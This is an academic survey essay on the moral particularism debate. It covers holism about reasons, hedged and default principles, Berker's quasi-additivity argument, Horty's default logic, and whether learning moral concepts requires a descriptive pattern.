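Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to what linguists call generics, sentences such as "tigers have stripes", which make a general claim without using "all" or "most". On this view, "lying is wrong" needs no rewriting, because it is already a generic. Generics differ greatly in how many exceptions they allow. Nearly all tigers have stripes, but "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though few mosquitoes do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thakral thinks "pleasure is good" might have fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong". "Torturing babies for fun is wrong" may have none,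 like the rule that bishops in chess move diagonally. But we can't tell from a generic how common its exceptions are, so "stealing is wrong" is a weak basis for condemning a particular theft. Thakral accepts that this brings the view closer to particularism.

Generics also raise a doubt about Ross. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, review evidence that people overgeneralize from generics. They argue that this undermines generalists' claim to be justified in believing universal principles without inferring them from anything else. Ross may have correctly seen that promises count, then overgeneralized to the claim that they always do.

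Väyrynen has worked out the most detailed account of hedged principles. He thinks that if lying is a reason against an act, one can usually ask why, and he calls the answer the reason's "normative basis". His principle is that an act's being a lie is always a reason against it, provided that the lie has whatever property makes lying count against an act. If lies count against an act because they undermine the useful practice of trusting people's word, there is no reason against a lie in a game of Diplomacy as long as it doesn't damage trust outside the game. If they count because one owes the other person the truth, the lie is innocent because the players agreed to that sort of game. One may also lie to a death-squad agent who is hunting for one's daughter, since he has no right to know where she is. People who disagree about the basis can accept the same hedged principle, and so can the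 strictest Kantian, who thinks that every lie has the relevant property, without exception.

This account is attractive because one property explains both the rule and the exceptions. A bare list of exceptions doesn't explain anything, and it can mislead. Suppose a judge who agrees with Dancy about the traveller adds "except under threat" to her principle about promises. Then she hears of a man who was planning a murder and promised to give it up only because someone threatened him. His promise does seem to bind him. If she had asked why threats matter, she might have thought to specify that the threat must be unjust.

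She can't tell from the principle alone whether the traveller has a reason to pay, because she also needs a view about what makes promises count. Väyrynen admits this but doesn't think her view has to be complete. Dancy has said he considers freedom of expression important without any definite sense of why, and he thinks cases like this are a problem for principles that build in an explanation. Väyrynen replies that someone can know that the importance of free expression extends to academic freedom and open debate about public policy, and judge those cases reliably, while remaining unsure about pornography.

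Particularists can accept most of this and deny only that the basis is the same every time. Perhaps some promises count because it is irrational to abandon a commitment without good reason, and others because the other person has acquired a right. Väyrynen answers that there would then be two principles of promising, each with its own basis. That is a reasonable answer for two kinds of promise. But if the basis kept changing, the principles would multiply until there was nearly one per case, and he doesn't claim to have proved in advance that this won't happen.

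Hedged principles may not be very different from Ross's. Suppose that keeping a lunch date would mean leaving a child to drown. For Ross, the child's life outweighs the promise. Someone with a hedged principle about what to do overall would say that the principle doesn't apply. Both conclude that one should save the child. Knoks models the two views in a simple defeasible logic, in which new information can cancel a conclusion, and suggests that they are closer than people may think.

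### Why there should be principles at all

None of this proves that there are moral principles. The most natural argument for them starts from explanation. Suppose Anna ought to help Adam, and someone asks why. "Because he is very badly off" is a good answer, and it seems to cite a general feature, since anyone could be badly off. Particularists agree that the feature can recur, but they don't think it has to matter every time it does.

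The generalist can then ask why it matters in Adam's case. Väyrynen's survey applies the same question to inequality. If a policy is bad because it increases inequality, we can ask why inequality is bad. One possible answer is that it is unfair, which would also explain why inequality might not be bad when people are worse off through their own choice. Deeper explanations seem to cover more cases.

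Critics reply that generalists rely on an outdated theory of explanation, on which explaining a fact means deducing it from a law. Väyrynen doesn't need that theory. He assumes only that an explanation is better if it still holds when some of the circumstances change, because it then shows what the result depends on. That assumption seems reasonable, but an explanation can hold across many variations on Adam's case without holding for everyone who is badly off. The argument therefore supports the existence of patterns better than the existence of principles.

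Other generalists appeal to the meaning of moral words. If "right" meant "maximizes happiness", nobody could understand the word without accepting a principle. But few philosophers accept any such definition, and the meaning of a word seems unlikely to tell us how to live. McKeever and Ridge, who are generalists themselves, also reject an attempt by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith to settle the dispute by analysing moral concepts.

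A more modest argument draws on T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. If that is what "wrong" means, anyone who says the traveller would be wrong to keep his money implies that some such principle forbids it, even if the speaker can't state the principle. Travellers seem to have good grounds for rejecting most candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Scanlon himself did not offer his theory as an account of what moral words mean, partly because it fits poorly with what people think about animals. That makes it awkward to combine with Crisp's example. Dancy also calls acts wrong while denying that he needs any principle to do so, and he doesn't seem to misunderstand the word. Väyrynen mentions a further difficulty. If people's reasons for rejecting principles explain which principles hold, then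 morality involves principles but they are not fundamental to it.

Ridge has a version that doesn't depend on Scanlon. He thinks words like "good", "ought" and "must" always refer to standards, whether the subject is morality, etiquette or chess. This version is harder to accuse of begging the question, because it relies on nothing peculiar to ethics. A particularist might still reply that the standard in ethics is what a person of good judgment would see in the case, and that this needn't be a principle.

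Christine Korsgaard argues that the principles of practical reason unify a person as an agent and give her control over her own movements, so anyone who acts rationally at all has already accepted Kant's categorical imperative. A sceptic who asks why she should be moral could not then coherently reject it. If the argument works, it establishes a principle that binds every agent. But someone who takes each case as it comes certainly seems to act for reasons without having any such principle in mind. Korsgaard can reply that this person relies on the principle without knowing it, but that is difficult to check. The principle would also have to be definite enough to decide cases, and Kantians who agree on the categorical imperative can still disagree about whether every lie violates it.

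The most recent arguments concern grounding, which is the relation between a fact and whatever makes it a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Gideon Rosen and David Enoch the view that morality resembles law. A driver's conduct is illegal partly because she drove at ninety and partly because the law forbids it. On this view, an act is likewise wrong partly because of non-moral facts and partly because of a moral principle. Berker thinks the non-moral facts make the act wrong by themselves, and that a principle helps explain why the act is wrong only by referring to those facts. Väyrynen describes an intermediate possibility, on which principles govern which non-moral facts ground which moral ones, without necessarily being part of the explanation.

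Rosen and Enoch pose the greatest threat to particularism, since on their account no act could be wrong without a principle. But the comparison with law is less helpful than it looks. Driving at ninety is legal until a legislature sets a limit, and it could have set a different limit or none. Nobody enacted the wrongness of torture, and it is hard to imagine the same torture being innocent because no law forbade it. If Berker is right, there may still be true principles, but moral facts don't need principles to make them hold, which is much of what Dancy wanted.

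### Principles as something to look for

McKeever and Ridge defend "generalism as a regulative ideal". A regulative ideal is an aim that guides inquiry even if nobody fully achieves it. Someone who adopts this ideal looks for the principle behind each moral verdict, and treats failure to find it as unfinished work rather than as a discovery that there is none.

McKeever and Ridge start from a point particularists grant, that people sometimes know what is right in a particular case. They use such knowledge to build default principles. For example, if an act would be pleasant, and nothing else about the situation explains why its pleasantness isn't a reason to do it, then its pleasantness is a reason to do it. Väyrynen objects that everyone knows principles with roughly this kind of hedge are true before learning the exceptions, so the principles don't help anyone find the exceptions. But McKeever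 and Ridge mean the hedge to be temporary. They argue that only a finite number of considerations can be reasons or interfere with reasons, because of what a practically wise person must be able to do. If so, one could in theory list all the exceptions in the principle and remove the hedge.

Suppose a judge is sure that the traveller owes the robber nothing and that the woman with the lunch date owes her friend her company. A particularist may be content to mention the knife. McKeever and Ridge would want her to ask why the knife matters. If she says that it took away the traveller's free choice, the man who gave up his murder under threat is a counterexample, since his promise seems to bind him. If she says that the threat was unjust, she can test that answer on the tenant whose landlord hinted at eviction. Even if she never reaches a principle without exceptions, she will understand coercion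 better.

This is a good reason to look for principles, but it is not much evidence that they exist. No number of failed searches would count against the ideal, because generalists treat each one as unfinished work. Particularists can look for principles too. Kuusela, in *A Particularist Account of Moral Principles*, answers Stangl's criticisms of Dancy by explaining how principles drawn from actual or imaginary cases can create general moral presumptions. But when a search fails, particularists, unlike generalists, think there may be nothing more to find.

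The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews worries instead about how people can tell when to revise their principles. McKeever and Ridge want people to revise them in the light of new considerations, but distrust Dancy's "contentless ability" to see what matters. If people can tell when to revise only by another contentless ability, McKeever and Ridge are relying on the kind of ability they distrust. If people use higher-level principles, these can easily seem to be an algorithm, and McKeever and Ridge deny that moral principles can work as algorithms. The reviewer finds that denial plausible for human beings judging every kind of case, but less obvious for an imagined computer that could survey all the relevant facts and derive its verdicts from principles supplied by wise programmers. Those programmers would already need to have the ultimate principles, though, and the reviewer thinks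 it very plausible that nobody now living has identified them.

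## Does context-dependence rule out principles?

If a promise gives a reason in one case and none in another, it can look as if no principle about promises could be true. Dancy has sometimes drawn this conclusion, and Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, quotes his admission that he had "been rash enough to claim that, given holism, moral principles are impossible". Dancy no longer makes that claim, but he still thinks holism leads to a compelling argument for particularism, and Schroeder estimates that Dancy spends close to half of *Ethics Without Principles* on the connection between the two.

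Holism does rule out one sort of principle. If the traveller's promise to the robber counts for nothing, then "a promise always counts in favour of doing what one promised" is false. But a generalist can look for a principle that fits both the traveller and the woman with the lunch date. The generalist can say that the promise is only part of the reason, and that the traveller lacked the rest. Or the generalist can accept that the promise is the whole reason, and state the conditions under which it is one.

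### Building the conditions into the reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett, Crisp, Hooker and Raz have all proposed that what holists call reasons, enablers and disablers are parts of one larger reason. On this account, the woman's reason to turn up for lunch is that she freely promised to do something permissible. The traveller never had that kind of reason, because he didn't promise freely, so his case is no evidence that reasons vary. Atomists need only say that each reason, when stated in full, counts the same way everywhere, even if the reasons are numerous and complex.

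Dancy answers that this longer description guarantees that she has a reason to go, but isn't itself the reason. A complete description of the day of the lunch, down to the number of forks in the restaurant, would guarantee it too, and nobody thinks the forks are part of her reason. So atomists have to explain why the absence of a threat is part of the reason when the forks aren't. Raz's appeal to whatever is relevant to evaluating the act would also include her ability to get to the restaurant, which even McKeever and Ridge leave out.

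The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Price with a further worry. If reasons are large bundles of facts, the same reason may hardly ever occur twice, and it becomes doubtful that people act for reasons at all. The woman sets off for the restaurant because she promised. She probably never considers that nobody held a knife to her throat, or that she wasn't drunk or joking when she made the promise. If all of those facts are part of her reason, she isn't acting on most of it.

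Dancy seems to have the stronger argument here, but it may not help him much. If an atomist manages to finish the list of conditions, there is a true sentence with no exceptions that begins "whenever someone freely promises to do something permissible" and ends "she has a reason to do it". If the atomist and a follower of Dancy both accept this sentence, they will agree about every promise anyone makes and disagree only about which part of the sentence to call the reason. That matters when people explain themselves, since a friend who asks the woman why she came would be surprised to hear "because you didn't threaten me". But one can respect this point and still hold the principle that a promise is a reason to do what one promised, provided that one made it freely and that the act is permissible. This version treats the promise as the reason and the rest as conditions, as Dancy wanted. To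 rule out such a principle, he has to show that nobody could finish the list.

Schroeder explains well why the argument gets so heated anyway. He thinks Dancy's real target is the assumption that every reason either is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances, or derives from one that is. Crisp and Raz hold something close to this. When Dancy says that a promise is a reason only given some further condition, they look for a more basic, unconditional reason behind it. Holism is a fair objection to the assumption because, even if a few features are reasons everywhere, there may be too few to yield all the rest.

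However, someone can drop the assumption and still have a completely general theory. Schroeder's example is a believer who thinks every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it. This believer can't add that disobeying God is wrong in its own right, because that wrong wouldn't depend on a command. On the believer's theory, nothing is intrinsically wrong, yet one explanation covers every wrong act.

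### Accepting that reasons vary and stating how

Väyrynen in 2004, and McKeever and Ridge in 2005, objected that reasons could depend on context and still follow rules. A toy example shows how. Suppose we score the act of keeping one's word like this:

score = 3 × promise × (1 − duress) − 2 × cost

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. "Cost" means keeping the promise would require a serious sacrifice from the person. A positive score means there is more reason to do the act than not, a negative score means the opposite, and zero means there is no reason for or against it.

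| Case | Promise | Duress | Cost | Contribution of the promise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunch with a friend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Lunch with a friend, at the price of a day's wages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Paying the robber a trifling sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paying the robber money the traveller's family needs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The promise contributes 3 to the lunches and nothing to the payments, just as a holist would expect. Yet the rule can be stated in one line and has no exceptions. Duress also behaves as Dancy thinks a disabler should. It stops the promise from being a reason for the act but isn't itself a reason against the act, since adding a threat where there is no promise leaves the score unchanged.

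A strict holist may point out that cost still contributes −2 whenever it is present, whereas holism is supposed to apply to every feature. One can fix this in the same way. If the woman is a pickpocket and the lunch costs her a day's takings, her loss arguably doesn't count against going. Multiplying the cost by (1 − ill-gotten) accounts for this, and the contributions of both features then vary. Schroeder makes the general point that an exceptionless principle about a feature need only sort the possible cases by whether the feature is a reason for an act, a reason against it, or neither. If the feature falls into more than one of these groups, holism is true of it, and the principle describes how its role varies.

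The formula also shows why holists and atomists have such trouble refuting each other. Multiplied out, it becomes 3 × promise − 3 × promise × duress − 2 × cost. In this version, the promise seems to contribute 3 every time, and the fact that it was coerced takes 3 away again. If we instead call promise × (1 − duress) a "free promise", the first term becomes 3 × free promise, a reason with a fixed weight of the sort atomists believe in. All these versions give the same score in each of the eight possible cases, so no one could tell from a judge's verdicts alone which version she accepted.

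McKeever and Ridge call the argument from holism to particularism "unsound or question-begging", and the example suggests why. Holists may mean only that what a promise contributes can change from case to case. The formula allows for that, so nothing follows about principles. If they mean that the contribution changes in ways no rule could capture, particularism follows, but only because they have assumed it.

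The formula also doesn't depend on how common threats are. If people made most of their promises at knifepoint, most promises would count for nothing, but the formula would be the same. Väyrynen makes a related point about default reasons, which Dancy describes as arriving switched on. Saying that promises normally count doesn't mean that they count in some definite proportion of cases. The proportion depends on what the world is like, which a theory of reasons shouldn't try to settle.

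Moral theories can have the same structure as the toy formula. On McKeever and Ridge's reading of Kant, the robber's delight at getting fifty pounds would be no reason to pay him, while a sick cousin's delight at the same sum would be a reason to send it. Yet Kant is one of the firmest generalists there has been. Scholars may dispute this reading, but the objection stands even if the reading is wrong, because the theory it attributes to Kant is coherent.

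### Cosmic accidents

Dancy replies that even if such principles are consistent with holism, they would be "cosmic accidents". If every reason depends on its context, it would be remarkable luck if that dependence followed a pattern simple enough to write on one line. Moral philosophers would be wasting their time searching for patterns that exist only by luck.

Generalists reply that whether a principle is an accident depends on what makes it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from McKeever and Ridge in which being good and being non-malicious pleasure are the same property, much as water and H₂O are the same substance. Pleasure would then be good in some cases but not in others, such as Little Joe's pleasure in squishing worms. But it would be no accident that pleasure is good unless it is malicious, just as it is no accident that water contains hydrogen. Few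 philosophers accept this account of goodness, but it describes a way things could be in which holism is true of pleasure and the principle is not an accident. Holism alone therefore doesn't make principles accidental.

The formula about promises also looks less like luck once someone explains the duress term. Perhaps a promise counts because it gives another person a right, and nobody can acquire a right by making an unjust threat. If so, the traveller's promise could not have counted, and the same explanation shows why other promises do. Nobody would believe a formula in which promises counted except on Tuesdays, even if it fitted every case so far, unless someone explained why Tuesdays mattered. So Dancy is entitled to ask generalists to explain any pattern they propose, but he hasn't given a reason to think they will always fail to do so.

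### What "counts in favour" could mean

To score a case, we first work out from its facts what each feature contributes, and then combine the contributions into a total, here by adding them. Particularists typically say that no finite rule governs either step. Berker argues that they can't deny a rule for both steps, because then nobody can tell what they mean by a reason. He calls the denial of a rule for the second step noncombinatorialism, because it implies that no finite formula takes us from the reasons in a case to the right verdict.

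Particularists can't accept two possible explanations of what it means to say that the woman's promise is a reason to go to lunch. The first is that the promise would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. This is the isolation test, which Dancy rejects and which would make every reason count the same way everywhere. The second is that the case for going would be weaker without the promise. Holists can't accept this because they think that removing one feature can change what the others contribute. In Dancy's example, friendship is a reason to do something for a friend, but doing the same thing for someone who isn't a friend might be better still, so removing the friendship could strengthen the case for the act.

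That leaves two ideas, that the promise helps make it right to go, or simply that it favours going. Berker thinks both make sense only if reasons combine in a fairly orderly way. Let r₁ be what the promise contributes and r₂ what everything else contributes, with reasons against the act as negative numbers. If the total is r₁ + r₂, a reason in favour always raises it and a reason against always lowers it. The same is true if the total is r₁³ + r₂, because the cube of a negative number is negative. But if the total is r₁² + r₂, a reason against the act with r₁ = −3 adds 9 to the case in favour. And if the total is r₁ × r₂, two reasons against, at −3 and −2, produce a total of 6 in favour. It is hard to see why anyone would call these considerations reasons against the act.

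Berker calls a way of combining reasons "quasi-additive" if reasons for an act always push the total up and reasons against it always push the total down. Most possible ways of combining numbers lack this property. So particularists who say nobody can write down the rule for combining reasons need to explain how they know it has the one property that their talk of reasons "for" and "against" requires.

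Berker offers particularists two ways out. They could concede that someone can write the rule down. They would then have to accept exceptionless principles and take sides on questions they would rather avoid, such as whether the right act is the one with the most reason in its favour or any act with enough. Or they could stop talking about separate reasons and say that only the situation as a whole makes an act right. Berker suspects that this is closer to the spirit of particularism. But holism is a claim about how separate reasons behave, so particularists who took this route would lose their main argument.

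Lechler (2012) replies in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?* that a rule can be quasi-additive even if nobody can write it down. Suppose the reasons simply add up in some situations, the reasons against an act count double in others, and no finite description separates the two kinds of situation. A reason against going to lunch lowers the total in both, so the woman can know that it counts against going without knowing whether it counts double.

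Berker had anticipated such a patchwork. His counterexample is a rule that adds r₁ and r₂ but subtracts 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10. Each patch looks harmless alone, but under the combined rule a reason of weight 10 in favour of an act lowers the total by 490. Lechler replies that only certain patches cause this problem and that particularists needn't allow them. That is fair, although Dancy would probably want more variety than a couple of unproblematic patches provide.

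Dancy seems to welcome cases in which adding a reason for something weakens the overall case for it. He compares reasons to rats, which can turn on each other even when they're on the same side. He illustrates this with the joke about the restaurant where the food is terrible and the portions are too small. Lechler doesn't find this example convincing, because small portions aren't a fault when the food is terrible.

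Lechler gives a better example. Some friends are deciding whether to go to a bar with live music. They learn that the musicians are bad, which counts against going. Then they learn that the band plays folk, which also counts against going because they don't much like it. But they aren't experts in folk and can put up with bad playing in it, so overall they are now less opposed to going. Suppose the bad playing counted −5 at first, folk counts −1, and folk also reduces the weight of the bad playing to −2. The total goes from −5 to −3, even though learning that the band plays folk gave them another reason to stay away.

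Lechler separates a reason's direct contribution (here −1) from its indirect contribution, its effect on the weight of other reasons (here +3). "Counts against" refers to the direct contribution, which always has the right sign. This seems correct, and it answers the charge that particularists are talking nonsense. It also fits Dancy's view that people deliberate by taking in one consideration at a time and revising the weight of the earlier ones as they go, whereas Berker seems to imagine them fixing all the weights first and then combining them.

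Lechler also thinks Berker asks for too much knowledge. If reasons have pushed in their own direction in every situation a particularist has considered so far, the particularist has some ground for thinking that they always do. That is right, but the particularist is then generalizing about reasons from past cases to new ones, which makes it harder to object when a generalist does the same with promises. Lechler's defence also does not answer the original question. The idea of a rule for combining reasons that nobody can write down is coherent, but that is no evidence that the actual rule is like that.

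### Writing the exceptions as rules

Horty (2007), in *Reasons as Defaults*, goes further than a toy formula and applies to Dancy's argument a branch of logic that computer scientists and logicians developed for rules with exceptions. A default is a rule that lets us draw a conclusion from a premise unless something interferes. Horty proposes that reasons are the premises of defaults that are in play. Here is a small set of defaults about promises.

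1. If you promised to do something, do it.
2. If doing something would mean leaving a child to drown, don't do it. (This takes priority over rule 1.)
3. If someone used a threat to get the promise, set rule 1 aside.
4. If the purpose of the threat was to prevent a serious wrong, set rule 3 aside.

For an ordinary lunch date, only rule 1 applies, and the woman should go. If she passes a drowning child on the way, rules 1 and 2 both apply and conflict, and rule 2 overrides rule 1 because it has priority. Rule 1 is still active, so her promise remains a reason, though a defeated one. In the traveller's case, rule 3 deactivates rule 1, so his promise isn't the premise of any active rule and gives him no reason to pay. Logicians call this undercutting. The logic reproduces the difference between an outweighed reason and a disabled one, which is often hard to detect by intuition.

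Rules 3 and 4 both apply to the man who planned a murder and promised to give it up only because someone threatened him. Rule 4 removes rule 3, which restores rule 1, so he has a reason to keep his promise. The same fact, that someone promised, has been a winning reason, a losing reason, no reason, and a reason again, and four explicit rules account for all four results.

Horty also allows defaults to settle the priority of other defaults. A fifth rule might raise the priority of rule 1 over some rival when the promise was solemn, which is roughly what Dancy means by an intensifier. Schroeder says that the model has room for all of Dancy's distinctions and explains them by general principles. He compares it with Ross's view that wrongness varies from case to case because it sums up the effect of duties that never vary. Schroeder suggests that claims about reasons may likewise vary because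 they sum up the effect of all the defaults, so irregular claims about reasons could still come from regular principles.

A particularist can ask why the defaults should be any more regular than the reasons were. The logic doesn't settle this, because it determines what follows from a set of rules, not which rules are true. Rules 1 to 4 imply that an actor has a reason to keep a promise his character makes on stage, and that a five-year-old who promises to marry a classmate has a reason to do so. Someone has to notice these mistakes and add rules to correct them, and nothing in the logic shows that the corrections will ever end.

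Some moral questions also remain open after all the rules are in place. Suppose the woman has promised to be in two places at noon and neither promise has priority. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Reasons as Defaults*, the 2012 book in which Horty developed the theory, describes two ways of getting from reasons to what one ought to do. On the more permissive account, something is obligatory if at least one acceptable way of applying the rules supports it. She then ought to keep each promise, although she can't keep both. On the more cautious account, something is obligatory only if every acceptable way of applying the rules supports it, so she ought only to keep one promise or the other. Choosing between these accounts means deciding whether a person can be in a real moral dilemma, in which she does wrong whatever she does.

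### Whether the exceptions run out

If the traveller's promise has no moral weight, no principle that gives promises a fixed weight can be right. The dispute is then about principles that state their exceptions, and whether anyone could list all the exceptions.

If only a finite number of features ever matter, and each is either present or absent, a finite table can list every combination with its correct verdict. Three features need eight rows, ten need 1,024, and thirty need more than a billion. Such a table would be a finite rule with no exceptions, however erratically a feature's moral significance changed from case to case. But it wouldn't be a principle in the sense that particularists and generalists argue about, because it wouldn't explain its verdicts. To deny that even this table exists, a particularist would have to say that infinitely many features can matter. Little comes close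 to this when she says that shoelace colour could matter given a rich enough story.

A few words can cover an unlimited number of exceptions. The phrase "unjust threats" covers threats made with knives or guns, a landlord's hints about eviction, and methods nobody has invented yet. The number of exceptions therefore matters less than whether they share a feature that explains why they are exceptions.

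The prospects look fairly good for promises. Coercion, deception, an immoral purpose and release by the other person account for most of the familiar cases in which a promise doesn't bind, and it isn't hard to see why each matters. But "unjust" and "immoral" are moral words too. A landlord might threaten to evict a tenant unless she pays the rent she owes, or unless she works for him without pay. To apply the rule, a judge has to know that only the second threat is unjust, and a generalist who wants to state what makes it unjust will need another principle with its own conditions.

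## Can anyone learn to judge new cases if there is no pattern to learn?

Most people could tell the landlord's two threats apart straight away, though few have ever thought about evictions. They learned words like "wrong" and "unjust" from a limited number of examples, and they can apply those words to new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people could not do this if particularism were true.

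Some critics of particularism begin with the way descriptive information changes moral judgments. Suppose we hear that a woman broke a promise, and we think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died because she broke it, and we return to our first view. Each time, our judgment changes because we learn another fact that someone could report without using moral words. Since nobody can learn every possible case in advance, people must have learned to recognize something that right acts have in common. If right acts had nothing descriptive in common, no number of examples would help people judge the next case. So there must be a pattern that links descriptive facts to rightness, which many particularists deny.

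The eight cases in the toy formula about promises help show how strong this argument is. If nothing limits which of them count as right, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into right and not right. Suppose a teacher tells a pupil the correct answers for seven cases. Two sortings still fit those answers, and they disagree about the eighth case, so the pupil can only guess. To do better, she needs some sortings to be more likely than others, as they would be if duress generally cancelled promises.

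However, the pattern can have exceptions. If duress cancelled 95 of every 100 promises made under it, and the other five followed no pattern, a pupil who expected it to cancel all of them would still be right 95 per cent of the time. Human moral judgment is certainly right most of the time at best. Our success with new cases is therefore good evidence that morality is fairly regular, but weak evidence that a rule covers every case.

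### Why supervenience gives only a list

Supervenience is the principle that two cases cannot differ morally if they match in every non-moral respect. Suppose we could describe every possible wrong act and its circumstances completely, in non-moral terms, and join the descriptions with "or". Any act that fit one of these descriptions would have to be wrong. This generalization would have no exceptions and mention only non-moral facts, so it might seem to be the missing rule.

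Philosophers call such a list a supervenience function, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides generally agree it isn't a moral principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and doesn't explain anything. Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, considers an explanation based on it, that this act is right because any act in a world indistinguishable from this one is right. That wouldn't satisfy anyone who wondered why the act was right. The list also wouldn't help a learner, because no new case will exactly match one she has already met.

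Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore need their point about learning as well as their point about supervenience. They also allow the pattern to be very complicated. Wittgenstein thought that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Chess and tennis both have winners, and tennis and bouncing a ball against a wall both take some skill with a ball. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games could still share the property of having at least one of these features. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends particularists against them but accepts that this reply isn't trivial. "Being chess or tennis or bouncing a ball" just lists the games, whereas "having winners or taking skill with a ball" might help someone recognize a new one.

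They also argue that words apply to things because of how the things are. People who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and people who oppose contraception as unnatural have to explain why they don't mind spectacles. If right acts shared no descriptive pattern, these demands would make no sense. Tsu replies that people use the word "jade" consistently even though it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. This shows that one word can cover unlike things, but a list of two minerals is easy to learn. To answer the argument from learning, particularists need to explain how people extend a word to an unlimited number of unlike things.

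### Concepts without a shape

John McDowell answers that moral concepts may be "shapeless", meaning that the acts they cover may have nothing in common that anyone could pick out in non-moral terms. It may be cruel to mock someone's stammer, to leave a dog in a hot car, or to tell a lonely man that his daughter is coming when she isn't. Someone with no sense of what cruelty is might study a long list of such acts and still not know what to add. McDowell thinks people continue the list correctly because they share interests and feelings, including a sense of what is outrageous and what is funny. Following Wittgenstein, he calls these shared interests and feelings a "form of life".

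Tsu illustrates the idea with filial piety. In China, people may see a grown man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents as showing filial piety. A foreigner could watch him do it several times, notice what the performances had in common, and still not understand what was pious about them.

McDowell also relies on Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. We can give him another rule to explain the first, but he could misunderstand that one too. At some point people have to find the same next step natural. If that is true even in arithmetic, it seems unfair to insist that competence with "cruel" must come from grasping a formula.

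But there is a formula for adding 2, even if the pupil gets it wrong. Wittgenstein's argument shows that a pattern isn't enough to explain how people go on correctly, but it leaves open whether they could do so without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that the argument applies wherever people use concepts or reason. If it threatened Kant's categorical imperative no more than it threatens the basic rules of logic, Kantians would have little to worry about.

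The encyclopedia distinguishes two theses about shapelessness. The weaker is that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't include a descriptive pattern. This is plausible, but someone who already knew which acts were cruel might still discover a pattern in them. The stronger is that there is no such pattern to discover. Studying the concept is unlikely to settle whether the stronger thesis is true, and McDowell says only that there need not be a descriptive pattern. Tsu thinks this modest claim gives McDowell an advantage, because Jackson, Pettit and Smith have to show that there must be one.

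A moral realist should be a little wary of McDowell's answer. If cruel acts had nothing in common except that people with a certain upbringing call them cruel, it would be hard to see how that upbringing could ever lead people astray. McDowell can reply that a sensibility may let people detect something without creating it, just as people need a certain kind of eyesight to see that a tomato is red. But this still leaves the original question of what the sensibility detects.

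Dancy uses his comparison with "and" to argue that people can learn a range of uses, and cope with new ones, without finding a common core. In 1999 he also appealed to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. On her account, people learn the features of typical birds, which penguins need not share. Tsu adds that people may learn defaults, such as "birds fly", and when to drop them.

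These accounts undermine the claim that all wrong acts must share a feature, but they give less support to the claim that no pattern exists. Being more like a robin than a trout is a pattern, and so is a set of defaults with the conditions under which each one fails. A dictionary can list the uses of "and". Particularists can reply that new uses will keep appearing, but people usually understand new uses because they resemble old ones.

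Jay Garfield, whom Tsu cites, raises a better objection. If the pattern is simple enough for people to learn, it is puzzling that nobody has stated it. If it is enormously complicated, Jackson, Pettit and Smith need to explain how people learn it. Particularists also need to explain how people learn to judge new cases. Nate Jackson (2016), who defends particularism, accepts that the view would face a serious objection if it could not make sense of moral education.

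### Must a good judge have a complete list?

McKeever and Ridge make a similar argument about people with practical wisdom, who can reliably tell what is right in unfamiliar situations. A wise person has to notice every reason present and anything that might disable it or change its weight, which she could hardly do reliably if the possibilities were endless. McKeever and Ridge conclude that the number of possible reasons and defeaters (their word for whatever stops a reason from counting) is limited, and that the wise person already knows them all and can state them. She can then work out the right answer from principles that have no exceptions.

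Leibowitz discusses McKeever and Ridge's example of Wanda, a wise woman who visits a completely alien culture. McKeever and Ridge think she should be able to judge what people do there once she knows all the non-moral facts about it. It is easy to see how she could do this if she has a complete list of what can matter morally, but not if she has only a knack for getting things right at home.

Schroeder doubts that particularists have to believe in anyone like Wanda. They believe that people sometimes know what is right, but it doesn't follow that somebody could know it in any circumstances. He admits, though, that the way people respond to fiction suggests a fairly wide ability. He also notes that McKeever and Ridge themselves think almost anything can be evidence for almost anything. A muddy footprint, a barking dog or a missing spoon can each be evidence of a burglary, and there are countless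 ways to explain each of them away. People can still know that a burglar has been in the house. If they can know this without a short list of possible evidence, it isn't clear why moral knowledge requires a short list of possible reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alan Thomas's related objection that McKeever and Ridge set the standard for knowledge too high. A woman can know that her car is outside without checking whether someone has stolen it in the last five minutes. Likewise, she can know that she ought to keep her lunch date without ruling out every fact that might cancel her promise.

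Leibowitz also objects that ordinary people don't have the complete list. If they can know what is right without it, perhaps wise people do the same thing better, and if they can't, hardly anyone knows anything about right and wrong. McKeever and Ridge might mean the list as a tidy reconstruction of what a wise person does, not a description of her thoughts. But Leibowitz doesn't see how a list that nobody uses can explain anyone's knowledge.

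He prefers to compare moral judgment with a skill. An experienced off-road motorcyclist can ride over ground somewhat different from what she is used to, and in very strange terrain she will probably learn faster than a beginner. Leibowitz imagines a woman called Wendy who judges as well as Wanda in familiar places and in places somewhat like them, but has no idea what to think in a radically alien one. It would be odd to deny that Wendy is wise. This seems right, and it fits the earlier point about the pupil who is right 95 per cent of the time. Real judges are good within a limited range, so the most we can infer is that there is a pattern within that range.

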